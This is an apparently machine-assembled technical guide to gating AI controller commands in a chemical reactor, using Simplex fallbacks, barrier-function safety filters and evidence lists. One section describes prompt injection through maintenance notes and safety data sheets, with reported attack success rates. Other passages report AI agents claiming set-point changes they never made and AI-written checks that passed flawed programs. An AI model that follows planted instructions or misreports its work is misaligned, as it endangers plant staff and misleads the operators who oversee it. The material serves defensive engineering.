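An attack like this would invalidate the reliability calculated for the example reactor's trip. With the trip disabled, only the relief valve remains, and it fails once in 100 demands. At 0.3 demands a year, the accident rate becomes 3×10⁻³ a year, 150 times the target. An attacker who disabled the trip could also cause the demand, so the true risk could be higher. The relief valve has no software to attack, so it is worth keeping even where the trip looks reliable enough alone.

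The trip therefore needs its own integrity checks. A separate computer can compare the trip's program and settings with an approved copy, but this may miss a change made only in memory. A periodic test can check the whole path from the trip's input to the valve by feeding in a simulated high temperature and confirming that the valve closes, but it only shows that the path works at the moment of the test. The FBI also recommends an isolated safety network, locked cabinets, and an alarm whenever the controller's key switch is in the position that allows programming. If one of these checks fails, the gate should withdraw the AI controller's permission to set the feed, because the analysis behind that permission assumed a working trip.

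### Instructions hidden in plant text

A language-model agent can also be attacked through the text it reads, which may include maintenance notes, alarm logs, manuals and tag descriptions (the labels that plant software attaches to measurements). The agent may treat text in any of these as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. Filters for suspicious phrases don't solve this, because an attacker can reword the text in endless ways. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

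Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested how often five models follow planted instructions when working with industrial paperwork such as safety data sheets and maintenance records. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the instructions succeeded, as did 57% of those placed inside the source document. Three of the models were small, so these averages probably overstate the risk with a leading model. But even the most resistant model, which followed 10.7% of the instructions overall, followed 45% of those to replace true information with false. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction.

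One defence is to keep free text away from the model that chooses actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which acts. None of these can carry a new instruction. In tests on shopping, scheduling and software repair, the success rate of attacks fell to zero from 31.7%, 63% and 98.9% respectively. Performance stayed about the same on the first two tasks, but the share of software bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45% because the acting model no longer received some useful detail.

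A typed value can still be false. A planted maintenance note could lead the reading model to report "agitator running", in the correct format, when the agitator has stopped. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. The gate should therefore get the agitator's state from an authenticated instrument, and the agent should supply only the proposed command, as an equipment name from a fixed list and a number. Approvals must also come from an authenticated record, because anyone can write "approved" in a note.

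The gate needs those measurements even if the agent's text is harmless. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one plant state and unsafe in the other. Without the plant's state, none of the models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. With it, the best model got both answers right in 13 pairs. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, as expected, because the same rules defined the correct answers.

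The gate can still use plant text if the text can only make the gate stricter. For example, a note that the agitator has stopped could block the feed until someone checks, but the gate would never permit the feed because of a note that the agitator is running. A forged note could then interrupt production with an unnecessary stop, but it couldn't authorise a dangerous command.

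## Listing the evidence each action needs

Before a gate can check a command, the plant's engineers have to list the conditions that must hold for each type of action to be safe. For each condition, they also list the evidence that will show it holds.

### From hazards to conditions

The list starts with the constraints from the hazard analysis. One constraint on the example reactor is that it may receive feed only while the agitator is turning and mixing. No instrument measures mixing directly, so an engineer restates the constraint as a condition the gate can test, such as agitator torque within 10% of its usual value.

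Most constraints, like this one, become conditions on the state of the plant. The engineers then ask what else the command relies on. Raising the feed requires the cooling pump, the trip and the fallback controller to be available. It also relies on a model, either the AI controller itself or a simulation, which must be valid at the temperature and feed in question. The AI controller must have authority to give the command, and its previous command must have taken effect, or it will be acting on wrong information about the plant.

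*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging actions that language models propose in process plants, sets out three levels of authority. A model may be allowed only to give advice, to propose limited actions for a person to approve, or to work within a fixed set of actions and operating limits. Its authority can be reduced during a shift if the evidence gets worse, but a request for more authority in the model's output can't increase it.

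For the example reactor, the conditions are:

| Command | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Stop the feed | None |
| Set the feed between 12 and 14.5 kg/min | Agitator mixing; cooling at normal strength; reactor between 80 and 95 °C; trip in service; fallback controller ready; model tested in this range; last feed command took effect |
| Set the feed between 14.5 and 15 kg/min | All of the above, and approval |
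| Feed up to 20 kg/min for up to five minutes | All of the above, reactor at 89 °C or below, and a timer outside the AI that ends the feed |
| Restart the feed after a stop | Agitator mixing; cooling flowing; trip in service; amount of unreacted feed known and small; approval |

Stopping the feed has no conditions because any condition could block the stop if a sensor failed, which is when stopping might matter most.

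*OperAItor*, which tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant, uses similar lists. A set-point change needs relevant process evidence, a loop in automatic mode and a verified measurement. Opening the reactor's emergency vent valve has larger consequences, so it also needs a recovery plan. An agent may not bypass a protective interlock, whatever evidence it has.

### Confirming that the last command took effect

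Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and stuck open. When the control system cut power to the solenoid that held the valve open, a light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the solenoid had power. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve in the same line, and part of the core melted.

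Other instruments contradicted the light. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, and pressure had risen in the tank that collected the discharge. The operators attributed the heat to a leak they already knew about.

A set-point read back from the control system has the same weakness as that light. In Joo and Kim's air-drying plant, the checking code writes each accepted value and then reads it back. This catches commands the control system never stored, which matters because the agents sometimes reported changes they never made. It would not catch a jammed valve, because the stored value would be the same.

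On the example reactor, the flow meter and the tank scale can confirm that a feed command took effect. After an increase from 13 to 14 kg/min, the meter should read about 14 and the tank should lose about 140 kg in the next ten minutes. The meter's random error is 0.2 kg/min, so a single reading can't confirm a change of 0.3 kg/min. Averaging 16 readings could, by reducing the error to about 0.05 kg/min.

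The same mistake appears in programs that AI writes for industrial controllers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs such programs against simulated equipment, describes one that commanded a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper closed too slowly, the lift rose without the workpiece. A longer wait would only have made this failure rarer, but the program could have prevented it by waiting for a sensor to confirm the grip.

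Even a correct command from the safety system may have no effect. If a fault prevents a vent valve from opening more than 20%, commands from both the control loop and an interlock to open it fully will not release any more gas. *OperAItor* records what the control loop and the supervisor each requested, what the safety system allowed and what the equipment delivered.

### Why the AI must not write its own list

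In D'Agati and colleagues' system, each request lists the conditions it relies on, and separate software rechecks them before releasing the command. This is useful because the requester has access to its own assumptions. But the software can check only the conditions in the request and any that the operator has added. D'Agati and colleagues therefore say that it enforces a narrower property than physical safety.

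Suppose the AI controller submits a command for a feed rate of 14.4 kg/min and declares two conditions, that the reactor is below 95 °C and that cooling water is flowing. Both are true, but the agitator has stopped. A gate that checked only the declared conditions would allow the command, and unreacted feed would build up. A requester that doesn't understand why the agitator matters is the most likely to leave it out.

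In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in engineering design software. In their running example, an agent has to widen the channels in a battery's cooling plate. The software can report a successful save while the channels keep their old width of 1.5 mm. Measuring the width would expose the error, but in one of their counterexamples the list of mandatory checks didn't include that measurement.

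The gate should therefore look up the conditions for each type of action in a list that the AI controller can't edit. A request may add conditions but never remove any. The operator who writes the list can still forget a condition, and Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that a gate passes any error its rules don't express. But other engineers can review the list for omissions before the plant runs, whereas an AI controller that chose the conditions itself could omit a different one each time.

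The evidence must also come from outside the AI. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model writes and tests control programs, compares each success the model reports with the log of the tools it ran. If the log doesn't support the claim, the system marks the result "unchecked". Similarly, *OperAItor*'s rule checks treat its model's diagnosis as a hypothesis, which can't count as required evidence.

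Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions. In GURU, learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. When the developers switched off the fixed rules, a measure they call compliance fell from 98% to 85%.

This result gives limited support for a plant gate because the experiment showed that fixed rules improved a design task, but didn't measure how many dangerous commands they would stop. The 2025 experiment used an older grid generator and measured how well its grids captured the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface, across 312 aircraft surfaces. Removing either of two learned parts reduced this measure by more than removing the fixed rules did, by 23 and 18 points.

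*OperAItor* provides more relevant evidence. Without an agent, its simulated plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The results below are for two language models, one of which was tested under a different decision schedule.

| Check on the agent's commands | Plant stops with GPT-5 nano | Plant stops with Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range only | 9 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 | 15 |
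| Fixed rules on evidence and authority | 5 | 7 |

The fixed rules did best with both models, although each combination ran only once per scenario and a difference of two stops could be due to chance. Both models are small, and the simulation paused while they computed, so slow decisions carried no penalty. With three models somewhat larger than Llama, including GPT-5 nano on the other schedule, the setups with validation had between five and eight stops.

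### Measurements, simulations and unfamiliar states

Direct measurement is the best evidence of the plant's present state, provided the reading is valid and the instrument measures the right thing. But a measurement taken now cannot show what the temperature will be in ten minutes.

A physics simulation can predict that temperature, as long as its model matches the plant. If fouling had cut the cooling by 10%, a simulation that assumed a clean cooling surface would predict that a feed of 14.5 kg/min is safe, though that feed would take the reactor over its operating limit. A simulation is therefore good evidence only if recent measurements support its important inputs.

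*OperAItor* also tested a 30-minute simulation as a check. With GPT-5 nano making repeated decisions, the plant stopped in five of the 20 scenarios, the same number as with the fixed rules. The check used an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state. A simulation of a real plant would have errors in both the model and the starting state, so this result is close to a best case.

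Learned models also need evidence that the plant is in a state like those in their training data. A statistical distance can measure this. Suppose the AI controller's training data have an average feed of 14 kg/min with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average temperature of 90 °C with a standard deviation of 2.5. Feed and temperature usually rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. If a and b are how far the current feed and temperature are from average, in standard deviations, the squared distance is

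d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the data follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary readings score above 9.2.

A feed of 15 kg/min at 85 °C scores 160, although neither value is unusual alone. The reactor is cool for that much feed, which could mean it is still warming up, the thermometer is wrong, or unreacted feed is building up. The gate correctly classifies the state as unfamiliar. A feed of 15 kg/min at 95 °C scores only 4.1, even though the reactor is at its operating limit. The score measures how unusual a state is, so it can't replace the temperature limit.

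The engineers must also apply the test to the state that the command will create. A reactor's current state may resemble past normal operation even when the AI controller proposes a feed rate of 20 kg/min, which is 12 standard deviations above the average. The evidence for such a command should include earlier runs at similar feed rates and compare their predicted and measured temperatures.

Detection can also be slow. *OperAItor* uses one score for distance within the plant's usual patterns and another for departures from those patterns. The agent's monitor raises an alarm only after three high readings in a row. In separate tests, it confirmed a failed pump within two minutes and a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 minutes, but took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing vent valve. With a feed of 20 kg/min, the example reactor would pass its operating limit in about half that time.

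### Agreement between models and stated confidence

Agreement between two models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves one bad command in 20 and their errors are independent, both approve about one bad command in 400. If half of each model's errors come from a flaw they share, both approve about one in 40.

*PLCWorld* gives an example of a shared misunderstanding. In one task, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and sensor X22 showed when the receiver had the workpiece. The AI-written program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, so it waited for X22 before opening the gripper. X22 could turn on only after the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed.

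The AI workflow had also written the properties used to verify the program, and these repeated the mistake of requiring X22 to be on before the gripper opened, so the program passed. The verification let the sensor inputs take any value and had no model of the equipment, so it could not reveal that X22 could never turn on before the gripper opened. Kim and colleagues then ran the program in a closed-loop simulation, where its outputs moved the equipment and the equipment determined the sensor readings. The gripper stayed closed in all three test conditions.

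The failure stalled the task but caused no safety violation. The verification was still of some use. The 11 of 100 programs in that workflow that passed every property succeeded in 37 of 40 test cases, and the three failures apparently all came from this one program. The programs that passed may have had easier tasks, though, so verification doesn't necessarily explain the high success rate.

Tests that an AI writes for its own program can have the same problem. In *SemaPLC*, the model derives the program, the test scenarios and the expected results from the same requirement. When Kim and colleagues adapted that system to their benchmark, 89 of 100 programs passed its checks, but in closed-loop simulation those 89 failed in 172 of 414 cases and violated a safety constraint in 81. The simulation could also have errors, since Kim and colleagues haven't compared it with measurements from physical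 equipment.

An engineer can test whether two pieces of evidence are independent by asking what single mistake would make both wrong. Wang and colleagues describe two engineering reports that agree because both use the same faulty mesh, the grid on which a simulation does its calculations. Two reactor simulations that take their cooling strength from the same old calibration are not independent either, even if different companies wrote them.

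The AI's stated confidence is the weakest evidence because it comes from the same model that might be wrong. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that it is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data, which is where the gate most needs reliable evidence. Misra and colleagues recommend measuring how often stated confidence matches actual success, but they report no such results in the first release of their framework. Even on familiar inputs, supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 95% statistical confidence would take 299 correct decisions in a row.

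Confidence can still help choose what to check. In *OperAItor*, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of 20 scenarios, and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18. Both included a true fault in their top three every time. A gate could therefore require an action to be safe under all three diagnoses, not just the first. Twenty scenarios is a small test, and a novel fault might not be in the list, so the ordinary conditions would still apply.

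### When human approval adds evidence

A person's approval can authorise a command without adding evidence that it is safe. If the operator sees only the AI controller's summary, the approval mostly reflects the AI's view. Misra and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong recommendation can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine advises.

Suppose 5% of the commands sent to an operator for approval are unsafe. An operator who relies on the AI's summary approves 99% of the safe commands and 90% of the unsafe ones. Of the commands this operator approves, 4.6% are unsafe, hardly better than the original 5%. Another operator, who first reads the gauges beside the reactor, approves 95% of the safe commands and 20% of the unsafe ones, so only 1.1% of the approved commands are unsafe. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a plant should measure how often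 its operators reject unsafe commands, for example in simulator exercises.

Approval adds the most when the person has information that the gate lacks. An operator may have heard an unusual noise from the agitator, or may know that a technician is working on the cooling pump. Experts can also find mistakes in the rules. Before *PLCWorld* tested any AI, four practitioners reviewed its 100 task specifications, and Kim and colleagues revised 18 of them in response.

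The approval screen should show the measurements before the AI's recommendation and prompt the operator for at least one observation from another source. This takes time, so a plant can require it for only a few commands. An AI controller that needed approval every ten minutes would interrupt the operator 48 times in an eight-hour shift, and the operator would soon approve commands out of habit.

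### The evidence for one feed increase

Suppose the example reactor is steady at about 85 °C with a feed of 13 kg/min, and the AI controller proposes 20 kg/min for five minutes to warm it up. The gate's completed table might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor between 80 and 89 °C | Two thermometers; the gate uses the higher | 85.0 and 85.6 °C |
| Agitator mixing | Torque sensor wired to the gate | 98% of usual torque |
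| Cooling at normal strength | Cooling-water flow and temperature rise | 99% of normal |
| Trip in service | Bypass switch and test record | No bypass; passed its last test |
| Fallback controller ready | Live status signal and a test of its output | Ready |
| Last feed command took effect | Flow meter and tank scale, against a command of 13 kg/min | 13.1 and 12.9 kg/min |
| Temperature matches the feed | Heat balance: 85.5 °C expected at 13.1 kg/min | 85.6 °C measured |
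| Present state familiar | Distance score, limit 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Model tested for this action | 12 earlier warm-ups at 18 to 20 kg/min | Peak predictions within 0.8 °C |
| Temperature stays below 95 °C | Physics simulation outside the AI | Peak of 91.8 °C |
| Feed returns to 13 kg/min | Timer in the gate | Set for five minutes |
| Authority to act | Authority table and operator's approval | Approved after reading the torque gauge beside the reactor |

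Every condition holds, so the gate allows the command while the evidence is still current. It logs the AI controller's stated confidence but doesn't count it as evidence. If the feed failed to return to 13 kg/min, the reactor would pass 95 °C about three minutes after the timer ended, so the gate has to check the flow meter promptly to confirm the reduction.

Several rows depend on the same two thermometers. If both read 6 °C low, the reactor would really start at 91.6 °C and peak at 96.7 °C, while the simulation would still predict a peak of 91.8 °C. The heat balance would expose the error, because the feed would be about 14.3 kg/min instead of 13.1.

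Good results in some rows can't make up for a bad result in another, a rule that Misra and colleagues also apply. If the torque were 60% of its usual value, the gate would block the command even if the simulation, the operator and the AI controller all supported it.

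## Checking a command against the physics of the process

The gate approved the five-minute warm-up partly because a simulation predicted a peak of 91.8 °C. That prediction was needed for only one command. A learned policy that sets the feed directly may send a new command every minute, and each one affects how the temperature will change. Engineers have two main ways to check such a stream of commands. The Simplex architecture switches control of the plant to a fallback controller before the AI can do harm, while a safety filter leaves the AI in control but adjusts its commands. Both methods depend on a model of the process and can fail when that model is wrong.

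### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is older than today's AI controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found better set-points for a production process and demonstrated them on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted them because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped the whole process. Simplex lets a plant try new control software that might contain mistakes.

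On the example reactor it would work like this:

1. The AI controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a feed every minute.
2. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, calculates its own feed at the same time so that it is ready to take over.
3. A monitor reads the temperature and works out whether the fallback could still recover the reactor a little later.
4. A switch follows a fixed rule and sends one of the two feeds to the valve.

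The safety argument relies on the last three parts and assumes nothing about the first. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart keeps upright. They invited the audience to put any bugs into the control program, and report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The title of a later paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001), became the idea's slogan.

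Simplex checks a controller by its effect on the plant, so the AI and the fallback can command different feeds without anything being wrong. A majority vote among three computers could not replace this check. If only one computer ran the new software, the other two would outvote it and the improvement would have no effect. If two ran it, they would outvote the third even when a bug made them wrong.

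The same arrangement works around a neural network. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies it to a learned voltage controller in a microgrid, a small local power network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for physical systems that use language models and other large models, but the paper is a research agenda rather than a test.

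### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Waiting until the reactor crosses its limit to take control from the AI is too late.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. Before each interval, the monitor checks whether the plant will still be in R at the end of it, whatever the AI does. If so, the AI keeps control for that interval; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. The plant starts in R and never leaves, because the fallback takes over while the plant is still in R. If the monitor waited until the plant was outside R, the fallback would start from a state where nobody has shown that it can keep the plant within its limits. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, call it a critical requisite that, at the moment of switching, the plant is in a set of states that the fallback will never let it leave.

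For the reactor, suppose the fallback's strongest move is to stop the feed, and the AI can send up to 20 kg/min. Switching also takes time. In a version of Simplex with three computers that watch each other, Sha and colleagues prove that the group replaces a faulty leader within two sampling periods of the fault becoming detectable. With one-minute sampling, the reactor could run at 20 kg/min for two more minutes. Starting from a temperature S, it would reach

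120 − (120 − S)e^(−0.08)

This stays at or below 95 °C only if S is at most 92.9 °C, so the monitor has to act by that temperature. If it waited until 95 °C, the reactor would peak at 96.9 °C.

That calculation assumes the reaction stops releasing heat when the feed stops. If the vessel still holds 10 kg of unreacted feed, the reaction can add another 2 °C, and the threshold drops to 90.8 °C. The reactor normally runs at 90 °C, so ordinary fluctuations would keep triggering the fallback. Capping the AI's feed at 15 kg/min would raise the threshold to 92.8 °C, and limiting what the AI can do in one interval is often the easiest way to let it operate over a wider temperature range.

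A better fallback also helps because it enlarges R, which lets the AI keep control for longer. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) argues that existing methods for designing fallbacks neither set a deadline for recovery nor look for the largest region from which recovery is possible.

Physical damage can invalidate all of this, because engineers calculate R for a particular plant. If the cooling fails, stopping the feed no longer lowers the reactor's temperature, and any unreacted feed raises it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha therefore add a second switching rule. A separate monitor estimates how far the plant's behaviour differs from the model, and the fallback takes over when the difference is too large, even if the plant is well within its limits. At 90 °C and 14 kg/min, the reactor's temperature should stay constant.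 If it rises by 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor has lost about 18% of its cooling, and the fallback can take over long before the temperature reaches 95 °C. But their method assumes that the sensors and actuators work, so it can't replace the checks on the thermometer.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The American standards body ASTM has published an aviation standard for this pattern, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for unmanned aircraft whose software can't meet the usual certification rules. In one of its examples, a system that pulls an aircraft up just before it would hit the ground, the human pilot is the unverified controller.

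The ASTM standard separates the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from a trigger threshold inside them. For the reactor, the bound is 95 °C and the trigger threshold is 92.9 °C. If the reactor exceeds 95 °C, the whole protective arrangement has failed under ASTM's definition, regardless of what the AI did to cause it.

Designers also have to work out the system's coverage, meaning the states in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. They may use the system only in those states. For example, a monitor could detect the unreacted feed left when an agitator stops, but a fallback that only stops the feed can't deal with it, so that state isn't covered.

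Two of the standard's other points apply directly to process plants. The timing analysis has to run from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and the designer should prevent rapid switching between controllers. If the reactor's fallback took over at 92.9 °C and returned control at 92.8 °C, control could switch between the two controllers every few minutes. Returning control only below 91 °C would avoid that. ASTM also warns against using run-time protection to make up for a badly designed controller, which on the reactor would spend much of its time switched off.

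### A safety filter for the reactor

Simplex replaces all of the AI's commands when only one may be slightly too high, whereas a safety filter adjusts only that one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the limit. The filter allows h to shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. In continuous time the condition is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

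where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the limit itself, h may not fall at all.

For the reactor, let h = 95 − T, and require that h after one minute be at least 0.8 of its present value. The next temperature is T + 0.2F − 0.04(T − 20), so the condition becomes

95 − T − 0.2F + 0.04(T − 20) ≥ 0.8(95 − T)

which simplifies to

F ≤ 91 − 0.8T

The filter sends the lower of this bound and the AI's command. At 90 °C the bound is 19 kg/min, so the filter cuts the command from 20 to 19. A minute later the reactor is at 91 °C and the bound is 18.2. If the AI keeps commanding 20, h goes from 5 to 4, 3.2 and 2.56, shrinking by a fifth each minute without reaching zero, so the temperature approaches 95 °C but doesn't cross it.

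If the thermometer may be off by 1 °C either way, the filter has to assume the highest temperature consistent with the reading. A reading of 90 °C could mean 91 °C, so the bound is 18.2 kg/min instead of 19. If the thermometer is in fact accurate, this margin keeps the reactor from settling above 94.2 °C, where the feed is 14.84 kg/min, only about 1% less than it could take at 95 °C.

The reactor's bound is a direct formula, but with several valves and limits the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the AI's. Solving the program afresh each time can be too slow for equipment that needs commands at very high rates, so *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for the answer.

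Barrier functions are also useful in Simplex. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a closely related proof, a barrier certificate, to calculate the set of states from which the fallback controller can recover.

### Where the filter's guarantee breaks

The reactor's bound assumes normal cooling. If the cooling fails at 95 °C, the formula still allows a feed of 15 kg/min, which would hold the temperature steady if the cooling were working. Without cooling, that feed heats the reactor by 3 °C a minute, and the reactor reaches the 110 °C trip point in 5 minutes. A filter that recalculated the bound every minute would reduce the feed as the temperature rose, but the reactor would still trip after about 9 minutes, because the formula allows some feed at any temperature below 113.75 °C.

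Measuring the cooling fixes this. If C is the cooling in °C a minute, calculated from the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water, the same condition gives

F ≤ 95 − T + 5C

Normal cooling at 90 °C is 2.8 °C a minute, so the bound is still 19 kg/min. With no cooling, the bound falls to 5 kg/min at 90 °C and zero at 95 °C. Because the bound now varies with cooling, the filter depends on the cooling-water instruments as well as the thermometer.

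If partial fouling reduces cooling by 10%, the original filter, still using the clean-reactor formula, would hold the reactor to 96.5 °C, slightly over the limit. At a constant 14.5 kg/min, the reactor would reach 100.6 °C. The filter keeps it cooler because the bound falls as the measured temperature rises. A wrong temperature reading can cause a larger overshoot. If the thermometer reads 6 °C low and the filter allows for an error of only 1 °C, the reactor can settle at 99 °C.

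Unreacted feed defeats the filter completely. After the 30-minute agitator stoppage the reactor is at about 41 °C, and the formula would allow 58 kg/min, because temperature is the only thing in it. A better barrier function would count the heat that m kilograms of unreacted feed could still release:

h = 95 − T − 0.2m

With the 420 kg that built up during the stoppage, h is −30, so the reactor is already outside the safe region even though the thermometer shows a cold vessel. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is finding a valid h for equipment with limited inputs, and using it afterwards is comparatively easy. This was true of the reactor, where the algebra took three lines but choosing what to put in h required knowing how the reaction can go wrong. Alongside the filter, the gate must still require that the agitator is mixing and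 the reactor is between 80 and 95 °C.

The filter also has to run on its own schedule. Its bound of 19 kg/min at 90 °C is valid for one minute. If the feed stayed at that rate for the ten minutes between an agent's prompts, the reactor would pass 95 °C after 5.6 minutes and reach 98.2 °C.

A filter that always keeps the plant within its limits can still make it behave badly. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can turn a stable controller into one that cycles endlessly, drifts without bound or settles in the wrong place. On the reactor, an AI that keeps commanding 20 kg/min leaves the temperature just under 95 °C, with no margin for the next disturbance. An alarm should therefore alert the operator when the filter has overridden the AI continuously for several minutes.

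### Predictive filters, reachability, shields and learned filters

A predictive filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the AI's proposal, respects every limit, and ends in a state known to be safe. It then applies the first command and plans again. At 90 °C, this filter would pass the proposed 20 kg/min unchanged for one minute, because that only brings the reactor to 91.2 °C and a lower feed afterwards keeps it under 95 °C. The barrier filter cuts the same command to 19 kg/min because it limits how fast the margin may shrink.

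Reachability analysis does most of its work beforehand. Software calculates every state from which some sequence of commands can keep the plant safe, allowing for the worst disturbance in the model. The filter then blocks only commands that would leave that region. For the reactor this means any feed that keeps the next temperature at or below 95 °C:

F ≤ 471 − 4.8T

At 90 °C, this filter would allow 39 kg/min, if the pump could deliver it. It is the least restrictive safe filter possible for the model, and it leaves no margin for delay. If the reading were a minute old, the filter would allow 39 kg/min twice and the reactor would reach 99.8 °C, compared with 92.0 °C under the barrier filter with the same delay.

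The usual way to calculate the region is on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. According to Bloor and colleagues, a distillation column may have hundreds, so the calculation is feasible for a single reactor but not for most whole plants.

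A shield enforces rules about the order of events. The designer writes each rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after the agitator stops, no feed until someone has cleared the vessel", and divides the plant's behaviour into a finite number of states. For the reactor, 90 temperature bands, agitator on or off, cooling on or off, and vessel cleared or not would give 720 states. Software works backwards from the forbidden states and marks every command that could make a violation unavoidable. The shield then checks each command against those marks. Shields suit start-up and shutdown sequences, where the order of steps matters more than the exact temperature.

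Learned filters replace some of this modelling with training. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns a barrier function either from an expert controller or by trial and error. It proves that the version learned from an expert is safe despite learning errors, and it tests the method on simulated vehicles.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing figures below for a benchmark with four water tanks.

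| Method | What it must know | Computing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Process model and a valid h | A formula or small optimisation for each command | Stays within limits while the model and readings are right |
| Predictive filter | Process model and a final set of safe states | About 2.6 million operations for each command | The same, provided the solver finds a plan |
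| Reachability filter | Process model and the worst disturbances | Very heavy beforehand, light while running | Safe against the modelled disturbances, with the fewest interventions |
| Shield | A rule and a finite map of the plant's states | Grows with the number of states beforehand, then a table lookup | The rule holds if the map includes everything the plant can do |
| Learned filter | A simulator or data | Heavy training, then about 21,500 operations for each command | Often only test results |

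The example reactor is slow enough that the computing time of any of these methods hardly matters, since an ordinary computer does a few million operations in far less than a second. The choice should depend on which model the engineers can justify. A barrier filter with measured cooling fits best here because an engineer can check it by hand.

### A timed requirement and how close it came to failing

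Some safety requirements allow a limited time for recovery. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such requirements on measured values. Suppose the engineers want the reactor to return to 92 °C or below within three minutes whenever it rises above 93 °C. For the six minutes numbered 0 to 5, the requirement is

always[0,5] (T > 93 → eventually[0,3] T ≤ 92)

The logic also gives a score, called robustness, for how far a recording is from violating the requirement. At each minute, the requirement holds if the temperature T isn't above 93 °C or if it falls to 92 °C within three minutes. The score for that minute is the larger of 93 − T at that minute and the highest value of 92 − T from then until three minutes later. The score for the whole recording is the lowest of the per-minute scores.

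| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 91.0 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Score, °C | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | | | |

The reactor is above 93 °C at minute 2, and the lowest temperature it reaches by minute 5 is 91.8 °C, so the score is 0.2. This is the lowest score in the row, so the recording meets the requirement by 0.2 °C. If the reading at minute 5 had been 92.3 °C, the score would have been −0.3 and the recording would have failed the requirement. If the thermometer may be off by 1 °C, a margin of 0.2 °C doesn't show that the reactor itself met the requirement.

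A monitor that only observes the process detects a violation too late to prevent it. Combining the same requirement with the process model gives a limit on the command. At minute 4, the reactor is at 92.7 °C and must cool to 92 °C within one minute. According to the reactor's equation, it will do so only if the feed is at most 11.0 kg/min, and a filter can cap the feed at that rate.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, works out when such a monitor can prevent harm from an AI agent. Every action must pass through the check before it takes effect, and a failed check must block the action. A second route to the feed valve, for example from an engineer's laptop, would let commands bypass the check. The monitor must also receive enough information to distinguish a safe history from an unsafe one. If a data link drops repeated readings, a rule that counts three readings no longer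 measures three minutes, so the reactor's monitor should use timestamps.

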